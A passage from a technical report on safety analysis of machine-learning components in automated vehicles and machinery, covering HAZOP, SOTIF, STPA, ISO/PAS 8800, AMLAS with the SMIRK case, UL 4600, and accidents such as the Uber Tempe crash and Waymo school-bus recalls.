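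Reichenbächer and colleagues, from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, want to obtain such distributions from customers' cars. Their software describes the movement of each nearby vehicle as a series of actions, such as a lane change, and fits an equation to each action. Sending only this description would save storage and bandwidth. They have not yet decided how to represent dependencies between the parameters. The description covers road users' movement but not their appearance, so it would help more with testing a path planner than a pedestrian detector.

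A simulator can contain only what its developers put into it, so expert review with guide words and checklists is also needed. Reviewers can add a new factor with very little effort, although even competent teams miss some hazards. The standard offers little help in combining these methods. *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a comment by ASAM, an association for automotive testing standards, criticised a draft of the standard for not explaining how simulation, test tracks and real driving should fit together.

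### Language models that generate difficult scenarios

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, automated the search for edge cases with two language models running on a laptop. They tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in order without hitting obstacles, which it detected with a seven-beam laser sensor. The robot had learned this by trial and error in 15 million random scenarios.

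The search repeats these steps:

1. The first language model reads a description of the room, the robot and the requirements, and drafts four layouts of obstacles and tiles.
2. The second model criticises each layout, and the first revises it.
3. Conventional code checks the format, and the simulator runs each layout 50 times.
4. If the robot completes 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times, or reaches less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes similar layouts. Otherwise it writes layouts that differ from recent ones.

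Hodge and colleagues compared 512 generated layouts with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot completed 82.0% of its runs in one random set and 79.6% in the other. It completed fewer in the generated layouts and had more collisions. These are the three generated layouts with the lowest scores and the one with the highest:

| Layout | Collisions in 50 runs | Runs out of time | Runs ending at a wrong tile |
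|---|---|---|---|
| Dense cluster of obstacles near the start, revised | 89 | 15 | 7 |
| Dense cluster near the start, original | 144 | 2 | 5 |
| Fewer obstacles near the centre | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Obstacles block the most direct routes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot had no trouble with the last layout, although it sounds difficult. In the first layout, the language model had thinned out the obstacles to make the layout more reliable. The robot collided less often but ran out of time much more often. Hodge and colleagues use the models' descriptions to identify triggering conditions, so a team would still have to vary one feature at a time to confirm them.

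The comparison also favours the language models. They usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random sets included many layouts with fewer, so some of the extra failures may come from more crowded rooms. Random layouts with the same numbers of obstacles and tiles would have been a fairer baseline.

The generated layouts covered less of the room than the random ones, though Hodge and colleagues have no absolute measure of coverage. They recommend using both kinds of layout. The search could vary only the number, size and position of obstacles and tiles, so it looked for new combinations of known factors and could not have discovered that the robot's sensor has trouble with glass.

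### When to stop searching

The York researchers stopped when they reached the number of scenarios they had set for the comparison. A team that wants to stop because the remaining risk is low needs a count of the hazardous conditions it has found, a record of how much driving it took to find them, and a limit derived from the acceptance criterion.

Statisticians can estimate how often new conditions will appear with a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose hazardous condition i shows itself λᵢ times per trip on average. After n trips, the probability that nobody has seen it is e^(−λᵢn), so the expected number of new conditions on the next trip is

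Σ λᵢ · e^(−λᵢn).

The expected number of conditions seen exactly once in n trips is Σ nλᵢ · e^(−λᵢn), which is n times as large. If f₁ is the number seen exactly once, the estimate is therefore

new conditions per trip ≈ f₁ / n.

In a hypothetical example, a team makes 10,000 test trips and finds 25 hazardous conditions: 12 once, six twice and seven more often. It should expect 12/10,000 new conditions per trip, or about one every 830 trips. If the acceptance criterion allows one new condition per 10,000 trips, this rate is 12 times the limit. If the number of conditions seen once stays at 12, the team would need 120,000 trips in total to meet the criterion.

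Ecologists use a related formula to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If f₂ is the number of conditions seen exactly twice, the formula gives an estimate of f₁²/(2f₂) = 144/12 = 12 conditions still to be found. This is a minimum, because conditions that are rare enough do not affect the counts.

Both estimates depend on assumptions that are hard to meet:

- The trips are independent and have the same mixture of roads, weather and traffic as later use.
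- Neither the software nor the traffic changes.
- Somebody notices every hazardous event.
- Analysts group events into conditions in a consistent way. If they merge "low sun" with "glare from a wet road", f₁ may fall although the risk is the same.

Deliberately searching for difficult scenarios violates the first assumption, so it can lengthen the list without showing how much is missing. The estimate also counts a needless stop and a fatal collision as one surprise each, so the team should calculate it separately for severe events.

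### Tempe, March 2018

Accidents are another way to examine the two methods. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. She was crossing away from a crosswalk at night, but the road was dry and had street lighting.

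The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away. According to the investigators' findings, quoted in Bus and Motorcoach News, the system tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It relabelled her several times, and *Blind Spot* explains that each change reset the tracking, so the system did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before the impact, it planned to steer around her, treating her as a stationary object. It did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

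The car was then travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) and had about 21 metres left. At the 8 m/s² deceleration assumed for SMIRK, it would have needed 20 metres to stop, so immediate full braking might just have prevented the collision, or at least made it much less severe. But Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically, and the car slowed only gradually.

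The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the lanes, and the performance insufficiency was the unstable label. The HAZOP guide word "other than", applied to the type of object, would have expressed a wrong label. But the sequence of label changes was more dangerous than a single wrong label, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima's error patterns describe that sequence better than a HAZOP row for one wrong output does.

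Other insufficiencies were in the specification. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system did not expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Applying the guide word "other than" to the condition "pedestrians use crosswalks" would have challenged this assumption. Applying "no" to emergency braking would have shown that the operator was the only safeguard, as in the SMIRK worksheet. Fortune (2019) reports that this safeguard failed because the operator was watching a video on her phone. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes ISO's definition of an insufficiency of specification, which also covers the inability to prevent or detect such foreseeable misuse.

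### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the car moved off and dragged her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision.

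Misjudging the impact and losing track of the pedestrian were performance insufficiencies. The rule was also a specification problem, because it let the car move without first checking that nobody was underneath. A HAZOP-UML analyst could have made this check a precondition for pulling over, and applying the guide word "no" to it would have given the deviation "the car pulls over although a person is underneath". A team that listed scenarios only up to the moment of impact would have missed the triggering condition, which was a person lying beneath the car after a collision.

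### School buses and other robotaxi recalls

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis over a conflict between two rules. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights but sometimes drove on before the lights went off. The cars were also meant to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, so the software moved a car on if it classified the car as being in the way.

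This was an insufficiency of specification, because the rules gave too little priority to staying stopped. The HAZOP guide word "as well as" would have described it, since clearing the way was an aim in addition to waiting. The triggering condition was a stopped school bus that the software classified as impeded by the car.

After the fix, a Waymo car passed another school bus for a different reason. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 a car in Austin stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A HAZOP of the software alone would have missed this error, but one that included the assistant's reply as a node and applied the guide word "other than" to it would have covered it.

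Three later recalls involved other conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers freeway construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a case involving a hidden police officer. The classification in the last two columns is an interpretation, since the recall reports do not use ISO's terms.

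| Condition | What happened | Likely insufficiency | Guide word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road with a 40 mph limit | An empty car detected the water, slowed down and drove in | Specification: the response was too weak | "Less", applied to braking |
| Freeway construction zone | Cars passed closure signs or drove between cones | Performance if the car did not recognise the zone; specification if it gave other hazards priority | "No", applied to recognition; "other than", applied to priority |
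| Officer directing traffic at a junction | The car followed the officer's directions, something hid the officer, and a collision followed | Probably specification: no safe response when the officer disappears from view | "Part of", applied to the directions |

A better water detector would not have helped in the flood case. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive on the day of the event, while it worked on a final remedy. This is the functional restriction described in clause 8, and it depends on recognising the weather in advance.

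The construction-zone events also show why a stopping rule needs independent observations. NHTSA's report describes 13 events on only three dates, involving one car on 11 April 2026, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks, so counting all 13 events as separate discoveries would exaggerate how much was learned from the fleet. Recording "construction zone" as a condition seen many times would also hide the differences between signs and cones.

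Waymo updated the software in June. In November, California barred its cars from the state's freeways after repeated incidents in active construction zones. Waymo also filed a new recall over closed lanes but did not yet have a remedy.

### Hindsight

Primatech advises adding "global nodes" for events such as floods and power cuts, and Waymo has had problems with both. Besides the flood recall, Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that its robotaxis froze during a power failure in San Francisco because the traffic lights were out. These cases don't show that a HAZOP would have prevented either problem.

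The evidence doesn't support this. Anyone who knows how an accident happened can find a guide word for it, and "other than" fits nearly any mistake. To prevent the accident, the team would have had to write the relevant row beforehand, among hundreds or thousands of others, and take it seriously enough to change the design. The cases above also include only conditions that caused trouble, so they don't show how many equally plausible rows would have led to costly changes without any benefit.

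Repairs are subject to the same bias. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian in Tempe and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune. Its engineers already knew the scenario, so this claim is weak evidence that the software would detect pedestrians in other unusual situations.

A fairer test would be to give several teams the design as it stood before an accident and count how many recorded the cause and recommended a change. The teams would have to be unfamiliar with the accident, which rules out most famous ones, but companies could use minor incidents they haven't published.

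### What field monitoring must record

Clause 13 requires the maker to define a monitoring process before release. Reichenbächer and colleagues list the events that an onboard recorder can capture: an emergency reaction by the system, an unexpected takeover by the driver, and a fallback to a safe state such as stopping at the roadside. A detector that misses a pedestrian may cause none of these, especially if the pedestrian steps back in time. The maker therefore needs to record more:

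| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Sensor data and intermediate outputs from several seconds before an event | In Tempe, the changing labels mattered more than the last one |
| Software version and model parameters | The school-bus events began after one release |
| Actions of drivers and remote assistants | A wrong answer sent a car past the bus in Austin |
| Number of encounters with each condition, including uneventful ones | Without it, nobody can calculate an error rate |
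| A random sample of ordinary driving | It can contain misses that triggered no alarm |

Counting encounters matters because a larger fleet will have more incidents even if its cars are no worse. Waymo found the first known school-bus event, on 22 September 2025, through its own monitoring. In October its engineers identified the behaviour while analysing a rise in the rate of such events.

Recording everything is impractical. SMIRK's modest camera, at ten uncompressed colour images per second, would produce about 39 gigabytes an hour. A car could instead keep the last half-minute in memory and save it when something unusual happens. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 20 metres, software can check the earlier images and count the misses. This doesn't work for a pedestrian the detector never finds, so the maker also needs to look for radar tracks with no matching detection and have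 people label some of the random sample. Privacy law may limit how long the maker can keep such images.

### Why retraining reopens the analysis

When monitoring reveals a weakness, developers usually collect more examples and retrain the component. Since retraining can change its output for any image, a scenario in area 1 is known to be safe only for the version the team tested.

The low-sun example, in which the detector missed 116 of 10,000 pedestrians, shows how an overall improvement can hide new errors. Suppose retraining with more low-sun images gives this result:

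| | Encounters | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 400 | 20 | 4 |
| All other conditions | 9,600 | 96 | 108 |
| Total | 10,000 | 116 | 112 |

The total has fallen and the listed weakness has nearly disappeared, but the detector now misses more pedestrians in other conditions. Suppose it finds 40 of the 96 people it missed there before and misses 52 whom it used to find. The difference of 12 has a standard error of √(40 + 52) = 9.6. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five, so the team can't tell whether the new version is really worse in those conditions. With four times as many encounters and the same proportions, the difference would be 48 with a standard error of 19, which would be fairly clear evidence that the new version is worse there.

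In the school-bus recall, the rule about not impeding priority vehicles existed before the release of 20 August 2025, but the fault appeared only when that release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations related to the fault between 25 September and 14 November. The recall report doesn't specify whether the change involved retraining, but retraining a prediction model could also expose an old mistake in another component, even if the new model predicts better on average.

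A test before release could easily have missed this. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses every week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If that means 2,000, the cars met about 14,000 in those seven weeks and received one citation per 1,200 encounters. At that rate, a test with 500 school bus encounters would have shown no violations 65% of the time. The true rate of violations was probably higher, since the police do not see them all.

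The fix also needed testing. Waymo installed it in all affected cars by 17 November 2025 and reported a material improvement, but by late January it had received at least four more citations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. At least one of the later events involved the remote assistant's wrong answer, which retraining the car's software would not have prevented.

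After each retraining, a team should run the old and new versions on the same recordings and count the errors that disappeared and the new ones for each listed condition. It can keep most of the HAZOP worksheet, because the meaning of a message and its consequences on the road stay the same. It has to recheck the measured rates and any safeguard whose behaviour depends on the retrained component. For example, if SMIRK's makers retrain its anomaly detector on the new images, the detector may accept scenes it used to reject.

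Reusing the recordings also makes them a less reliable test, because developers who keep choosing the version that does best on them gradually fit the detector to those scenes, even without training on them. Developers should therefore hold back recordings from some recent drives until the final test of each release.

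## Standards and methods that add what the two lack

A company that keeps retraining a detector needs requirements for its training data, a way to find problems in how working parts interact, and an argument that the latest version is safe enough. HAZOP and ISO 21448 offer little help with any of these. Several other standards and methods help more, though most come with worked examples and very few measurements.

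### Requirements for data and training: ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems in series-production vehicles. The causes of danger it covers include "output insufficiencies", meaning outputs of an AI component that are not good enough for the task. ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026.

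The specification extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 without replacing them. In the process Abbaspour and colleagues describe, a SOTIF analysis first identifies the hazard. If a learned component contributes to the risk, the team writes AI safety requirements for it and derives data requirements from those. The team links these two sets of requirements in both directions, so an engineer who finds a flaw in the data can look up which safety requirement it affects. After release, the team monitors the component and must reapprove any modified version before putting it into operation.

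A project can also use ISO/PAS 8800 without ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) combines ISO/PAS 8800 only with ISO 26262 for software that estimates a battery's charge, because that system has no complex sensors.

AI safety requirements come from several places. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate this with the component that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed:

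| Source | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|
| SOTIF analysis | Use several kinds of sensor to confirm the car's location |
| A desired property, here robustness | Lose less than 1% accuracy when the satellite position is off by 5 metres |
| Safety analysis of the component | If confidence falls below 0.80, alert the driver and start slowing down within 100 milliseconds |
| A known insufficiency, sensors that drift | Check the camera's calibration every ten minutes |

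If tests then show too much risk, the team tightens the requirements, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. Abbaspour and colleagues do not derive either value from the risk. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into error rates for the AI component. This has not been done for level 3 systems, in which drivers may stop watching the road until the car prompts them to take over. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore helps a team track a performance target but does not supply one.

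It leaves other decisions to the developer too. According to ISO, it covers the principles of established kinds of machine learning but not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, and it has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. ISO also says that it doesn't cover AI elements outside the vehicle, although developers may use it as a reference if their field has nothing better. Developers also choose how to analyse the component, and Abbaspour and colleagues list HAZOP and STPA among the methods.

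### What a data requirement can miss

AI safety requirements come partly from the input space, the range of inputs a model has to handle. The input space is related to the operational design domain, which describes roads, weather and traffic, but it describes the data that reaches the model. For example, mounting a camera a few centimetres lower changes every image but leaves the operational design domain the same.

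Borg and colleagues developed SMIRK before ISO/PAS 8800 existed, but their documents show what such requirements look like. They list 20 data requirements under four headings: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The images must match the car's camera and its position, and must show pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, moving at 0 to 15 km/h. The box drawn around a pedestrian must contain the whole person and be no more than 10% larger than necessary.

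The images must also represent every type of pedestrian in the domain, including children and construction workers. The data set as a whole meets this requirement, but its only child and only construction worker are in the images reserved for the final test. The makers used different figures for training and the final test because the simulated scenes were so alike that a figure seen in training would have made the test too easy.

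*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists completeness and independence among the data properties in ISO/PAS 8800. SMIRK's makers could not fully achieve both with only eight figures. A completeness requirement should therefore apply separately to the training data and the test data. To meet it, the makers would have needed a second figure of every type, including another child and another construction worker.

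### Functional safety outside cars: ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

Engineers who build presses, lifts or chemical plants cannot simply adopt a standard for road vehicles. For them, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, collects guidance on AI and functional safety. It distinguishes three uses of AI, illustrated here with a factory:

- AI performs the safety function itself, as when a learned camera system stops a press because a hand is in the way.
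- A conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls, as when a light barrier stops a robot arm.
- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function, for example to write its tests.

The light barrier is the easiest of these to justify, because engineers can assess it with established methods regardless of how the robot arm behaves. Engineers can use such a safeguard only if a simple sensor can detect the danger. SMIRK uses radar to detect an object in the lane but relies on its learned detector to distinguish a person from a traffic cone.

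The report divides the work on a model into creation, validation and execution. It gives guidance on deriving acceptance criteria but does not prescribe a single method. The technical specification TS 22440 is meant to add requirements. Its first part, which ISO/IEC registered as a project in May 2024, contains the requirements, the second contains guidance and the third gives examples. The specification applies to all kinds of AI but, according to ISO/IEC, includes specific details on machine learning. The project entry in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* states that engineers are to use it alongside the functional safety standards that already apply to their products. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the third part on 11 April 2026. Comments at that stage can still change the text, so anyone who wants to rely on TS 22440 in late 2026 should check which parts have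 been published.

### Hazards between parts that work as designed: STPA

A HAZOP team examines one node at a time, so it may overlook an accident in which every node does its job. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and asks how the system could fail to prevent it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe four steps, applied here to SMIRK as an illustration:

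| Step | Emergency brake |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the losses, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that prevent the hazards | A pedestrian dies; the car does not brake on a collision course; the car must brake for every pedestrian on such a course |
| 2. Draw the control structure | The perception software triggers the brake manager, which controls the brakes; the radar and camera report back; the driver can also brake |
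| 3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe | The brake command is absent, wrong, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or too short |
| 4. Find scenarios that explain each unsafe action | The command is absent because the safety cage rejected a real pedestrian |

The case in the last row could happen in SMIRK. Borg and colleagues added a rule to the safety cage that once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, it stays rejected whatever later images show. A pedestrian in unusual clothes could trigger this rule. The pedestrian detector finds the person, but the anomaly detector correctly flags the image as unfamiliar, and the rule discards the object permanently. The car does not brake, even though every part has worked as its designers intended.

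The makers switch the anomaly detector off within 10 metres of the car, where it is unreliable. At 70 km/h, that is too late for an object the detector has wrongly rejected, because the car needs about 24 metres to stop. A possible remedy is to accept a rejected object after several clear detections, though this would allow some needless braking.

A HAZOP team can find the same scenario by making the safety cage a node and applying the guide word "no" to its output. The earlier SMIRK worksheet treated the cage only as a safeguard. STPA makes this mistake less likely because the team has to ask how each controller's own actions could cause harm.

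Hong and colleagues do not compare STPA with HAZOP, and Qi and colleagues compare them only in discussion, so neither shows whether STPA finds more hazards in practice. A useful experiment would give SMIRK's public design to two sets of teams, one for each method, and count the hazards each set found.

STPA also takes a lot of expert time. Hong and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to speed up a modified version of it for an app that recommends hiking trails. The model produced 145 losses and 1,159 hazards from 20 stakeholder groups. The researchers merged the hazards into 50 and designed remedies for three of them. Listing the hazards cost less than two dollars, but people still had to decide which ones mattered.

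### Joining the evidence: AMLAS and the SMIRK safety case

A team that has used several of these methods ends up with worksheets, requirements and test reports. A safety case joins them into one argument. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, gives the steps for the part of the argument that concerns a learned component. It asks for 34 documents or other pieces of evidence in six stages:

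| AMLAS stage | What SMIRK's makers did |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Assigned the hazards of missed pedestrians and "ghost braking" to the learned component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Set limits on errors and had reviewers from all partner organisations inspect them |
| 3. Data | Wrote the data requirements and generated three separate sets of images |
| 4. Training | Trained the detector and chose its confidence threshold, 0.448, to limit false detections |
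| 5. Verification | Had engineers who had not built the model test it on 208,884 unseen images |
| 6. Deployment | Tested the whole system in the simulator |

Borg and colleagues used SOTIF for the system and AMLAS for its learned component. They began with a prototype, then followed the SOTIF process, including a hazard workshop, to write the safety requirement for the whole system, which AMLAS takes as its starting point. When tests showed a weakness, they returned to the SOTIF step for modifying the function. They found the two compatible because both allow iteration, and because SOTIF covers sensors and brakes while AMLAS specifies the evidence for the model.

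Workshop participants rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but easy to control, since the driver can brake. They rated ghost braking as severe and almost impossible to control. These ratings help explain why the safety cage guards only against ghost braking.

### What the tests showed

The table compares the requirements with the results on the images reserved for verification:

| Requirement | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
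|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-image runs with more than one miss, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. Their conclusion holds for the last row only because their test used a limit of 3%. The written requirement is that 99% of runs must pass, and the complete system does not meet it.

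The anomaly detector was needed to meet the limit on false detections. Within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All of the added misses were within 50 metres, where they matter most.

The verification images show three figures: a boy, a woman in business clothes and a male construction worker. According to the published counts, 249 of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres were of the boy and at most 87 were of the woman, which leaves at least 2,591 for the construction worker. Each figure appears in about 30,700 images at this range, so SMIRK missed the worker in roughly 8.4% of his images, above its limit of 7%. Without the anomaly detector, it missed him in only 54 images across all distances. His clothes are the most likely reason, since the three adults in the training data wore casual or business clothes.

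In this simulator, the lack of work clothes in the training data did more damage than the lack of children, although the latter was a sensible entry for a HAZOP worksheet. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group, but the complete system found the boy in 99.4% of images within 80 metres, and most of its failures with him were farther away than the requirements cover. The safety case contained the numbers that show this, but its analysis divided the results by sex, age, speed and distance, not by clothing.

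The tests of the whole system gave better results. The makers reduced 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, figure and direction to 25 scenarios that include every pair of values. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car driving at 16 m/s, and braking made almost no difference. In 13 further scenarios, SMIRK did not brake for cones, cubes or other shapes. It passed again when the makers varied all the numbers by up to 10%.

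Four of the 25 scenarios used the construction worker. Including their varied versions, there were eight such tests, none with a failure to brake. By the zero-failure formula, eight independent trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 31%.

### What SMIRK's makers say is missing

The simulated world contains almost nothing its makers did not put there, so the detector encountered very few objects it could mistake for a person. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify such negative examples for synthetic data. Every simulated pedestrian also returned the same radar signal, and more realistic signals might have changed the results of the system tests. The complete system found only 78% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. Borg and colleagues have not worked out how the safety case would carry over to a real car, or to one with several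 interacting assistance systems, but they expect the requirements to carry over better than the work on data and deployment.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, object that producing the evidence for AMLAS is laborious and mostly manual, and that the method deals mainly with development, not with systems that keep learning in use. The manual work is probably the biggest obstacle for a maker that retrains often. Even SMIRK, limited to one pedestrian on an empty road, needed a large safety case.

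### The whole vehicle: UL 4600

AMLAS covers only the learned component and its integration, while UL 4600 is a safety standard for complete autonomous vehicles. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), UL 4600 differs from the ISO standards in counting damage to property, animals and the environment as losses, as well as injury to people. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks of all hazards, whereas teams following ISO 26262 usually check that each hazard is acceptable by itself. If 50 independent hazards each cause one accident in 10 million kilometres, together they cause one every 200,000 kilometres.

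UL 4600 also allows for uncertainty at release. Makers must define safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety argument still holds in use, and feed the results back into development. For SMIRK, a good indicator would be the share of radar objects that the anomaly detector rejects after the pedestrian detector has accepted them. A sudden rise might mean that the appearance of pedestrians had changed, for example because road workers had new uniforms.

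Under UL 4600, "safe" means that the risk is acceptable as the safety case itself defines it. This gives the people who write the safety case considerable freedom, which the standard offsets with long lists of points for them to consider.

### Are the definitions of safety too narrow?

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and harm as injury to people. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, argue that this is too narrow for a car without a driver. They give four reasons:

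- **Unknown hazards.** Developers assume that they can find enough hazards before release. If there are a great many, each very rare, a substantial risk may remain.
- **Operating limits.** Human drivers decide when conditions are too bad to drive. An autonomous car has to recognise this itself and respond safely if, say, a sudden downpour takes it outside its operational design domain.
- **Effects on others.** The San Francisco fire department reported 74 cases in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Many of the cars had stopped because they could not go on safely. Nobody has definitively shown that these cases injured anyone, but a fire engine that arrives late can cost lives.
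- **Law and fairness.** Suppose autonomous cars halved all road deaths but doubled the number of pedestrians killed. The total risk would fall, and many people would still reject the result.

Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. One would usually be a limit on total risk. Others could forbid certain behaviour, such as rolling through stop signs, or limit the harm done to any one group.

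Defenders of the standards can reply that the present terms are broad enough. Unreasonable risk already means risk that society would judge unacceptable by its moral concepts, which can include unfairness, and the death of a patient because a robotaxi blocked an ambulance counts as harm. Koopman and Widen answer that standards should be explicit, because companies have a strong incentive to choose the interpretation that makes compliance cheapest.

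They are right about the incentive, and the choice of definition affects the analysis. If the design intent in a HAZOP is "stop when the car cannot continue safely", a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station has not deviated from it. The team finds this hazard only if the design intent also includes "and leave room for emergency vehicles".

A better defence of narrow terms is that they are practical. A team can estimate collisions per kilometre and test the result against a limit. It is much harder to show that a car meets every constraint that any affected group might reasonably set, and the proposed definitions do not settle whose constraint prevails when two conflict. Koopman and Widen accept that ISO 26262 may keep narrower terms as long as these do not prevent a maker from using the wider ones. They call their definitions the start of a discussion. A team could use ISO 21448 for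 hazardous driving and list the other constraints in a safety case under UL 4600.

### Choosing a method for each gap

| Gap | Method | Evidence that it closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for training and test data | ISO/PAS 8800 | Worked examples; they do not measure whether fewer hazards remain |
| An error limit for one component, derived from the vehicle's acceptance criterion | A fault tree or MoSAFE; ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the limit exists | A simulated braking scenario for MoSAFE; the fault-tree example leaves the top figure open |
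| Proof that the limit holds in each condition | Separate tests for each condition, as Patel and Jung ran for laser detectors | The method works, but their data had too few independent sequences for strict limits |
| Functional safety of AI outside cars | ISO/IEC TR 5469, later TS 22440 | None; TR 5469 is guidance, not a trial |
| Hazards between parts that work as designed | STPA | Demonstrations; neither Hong and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues counted its findings against HAZOP's |
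| An argument for the learned component | AMLAS | One complete case in a simulator, which passed although SMIRK missed one figure more often than its limit allows |
| Total risk of the vehicle, and changes after release | UL 4600 | Reasons from Koopman and Widen, but no measurements |
| Harm without a crash, and unfair patterns of harm | Koopman and Widen's wider definitions | None; they are a proposal |

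## Applying the methods outside road vehicles

SMIRK suits both methods unusually well. Its makers wrote down what it should do and restricted it to an empty road in daylight. Anyone who knows its speed and brakes can also calculate how a missed pedestrian leads to a collision. Other systems with learned components often lack at least one of these advantages.

### What the methods need from a system

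HAZOP needs a stated intent because, as Qi and colleagues note, it looks for problems only in deviations from one. It also needs guide words that suit the system. Guiochet warns that too many or too few guide words make the results questionable, and that there is no systematic way to adapt them to a new field, so the outcome depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them.

SOTIF also needs a bounded operational domain, because the team must limit its search for triggering conditions. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving* calls it a critical oversight that traditional HAZOP does not explicitly consider the operational design domain. Finally, ISO ties SOTIF to the intended functionality of the whole vehicle, so the team must be able to trace a component's output to what the vehicle does and then to an injury, which is easier when there are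 few steps between them.

| System | Stated intent | Operational domain | Path from output to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated excavator | Dig a trench of a given depth without hitting anyone | A work site, which changes as the machine digs | Short: the machine hits someone or tips over |
| Software that looks for cancer in biopsy images | Flag the images that show cancer | One kind of biopsy, prepared with one kind of stain | Longer: a doctor reads the output and decides |
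| Language-model agent with access to a company's software | Carry out whatever task a user sets | Open | One step or many, depending on the tools |

### Earth-moving machines

ISO is drafting a counterpart to ISO 21448 for excavators, bulldozers and similar machines. ISO's *Earth moving machinery* (ISO/CD 6135) covers automation levels 1 to 5 and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The project began on 14 March 2025, according to the *Earth moving machinery* entry from DIN, the German standards institute. ISO opened the consultation on the draft on 19 May 2026. DIN still listed the document as a committee draft in early September, so the text can still change before publication.

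Much of the scope repeats that of ISO 21448, such as the exclusion of cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. Three other provisions matter for learned components:

- The standard will not apply to machines that go on learning in use. Developers may still train a component before release.
- It will apply to an existing system that a maker adapts for a new operational design domain. A detector that worked in a quarry would need a new analysis before it went to work beside a road.
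- It will not cover cameras, radar and other visibility aids that have no effect on the machine's motion.

Under the last exclusion, the standard would not cover a learned camera system that warns an excavator's driver about people behind the machine but cannot stop it. Yet if the driver comes to rely on the warning, failing to detect a person is nearly as dangerous as SMIRK failing to detect a pedestrian.

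The subtitle of the French version, ISO's *Engins de terrassement*, translates as "safety of control systems with non-deterministic aspects". "Non-deterministic" only loosely describes a trained detector, which usually produces the same output for the same image.

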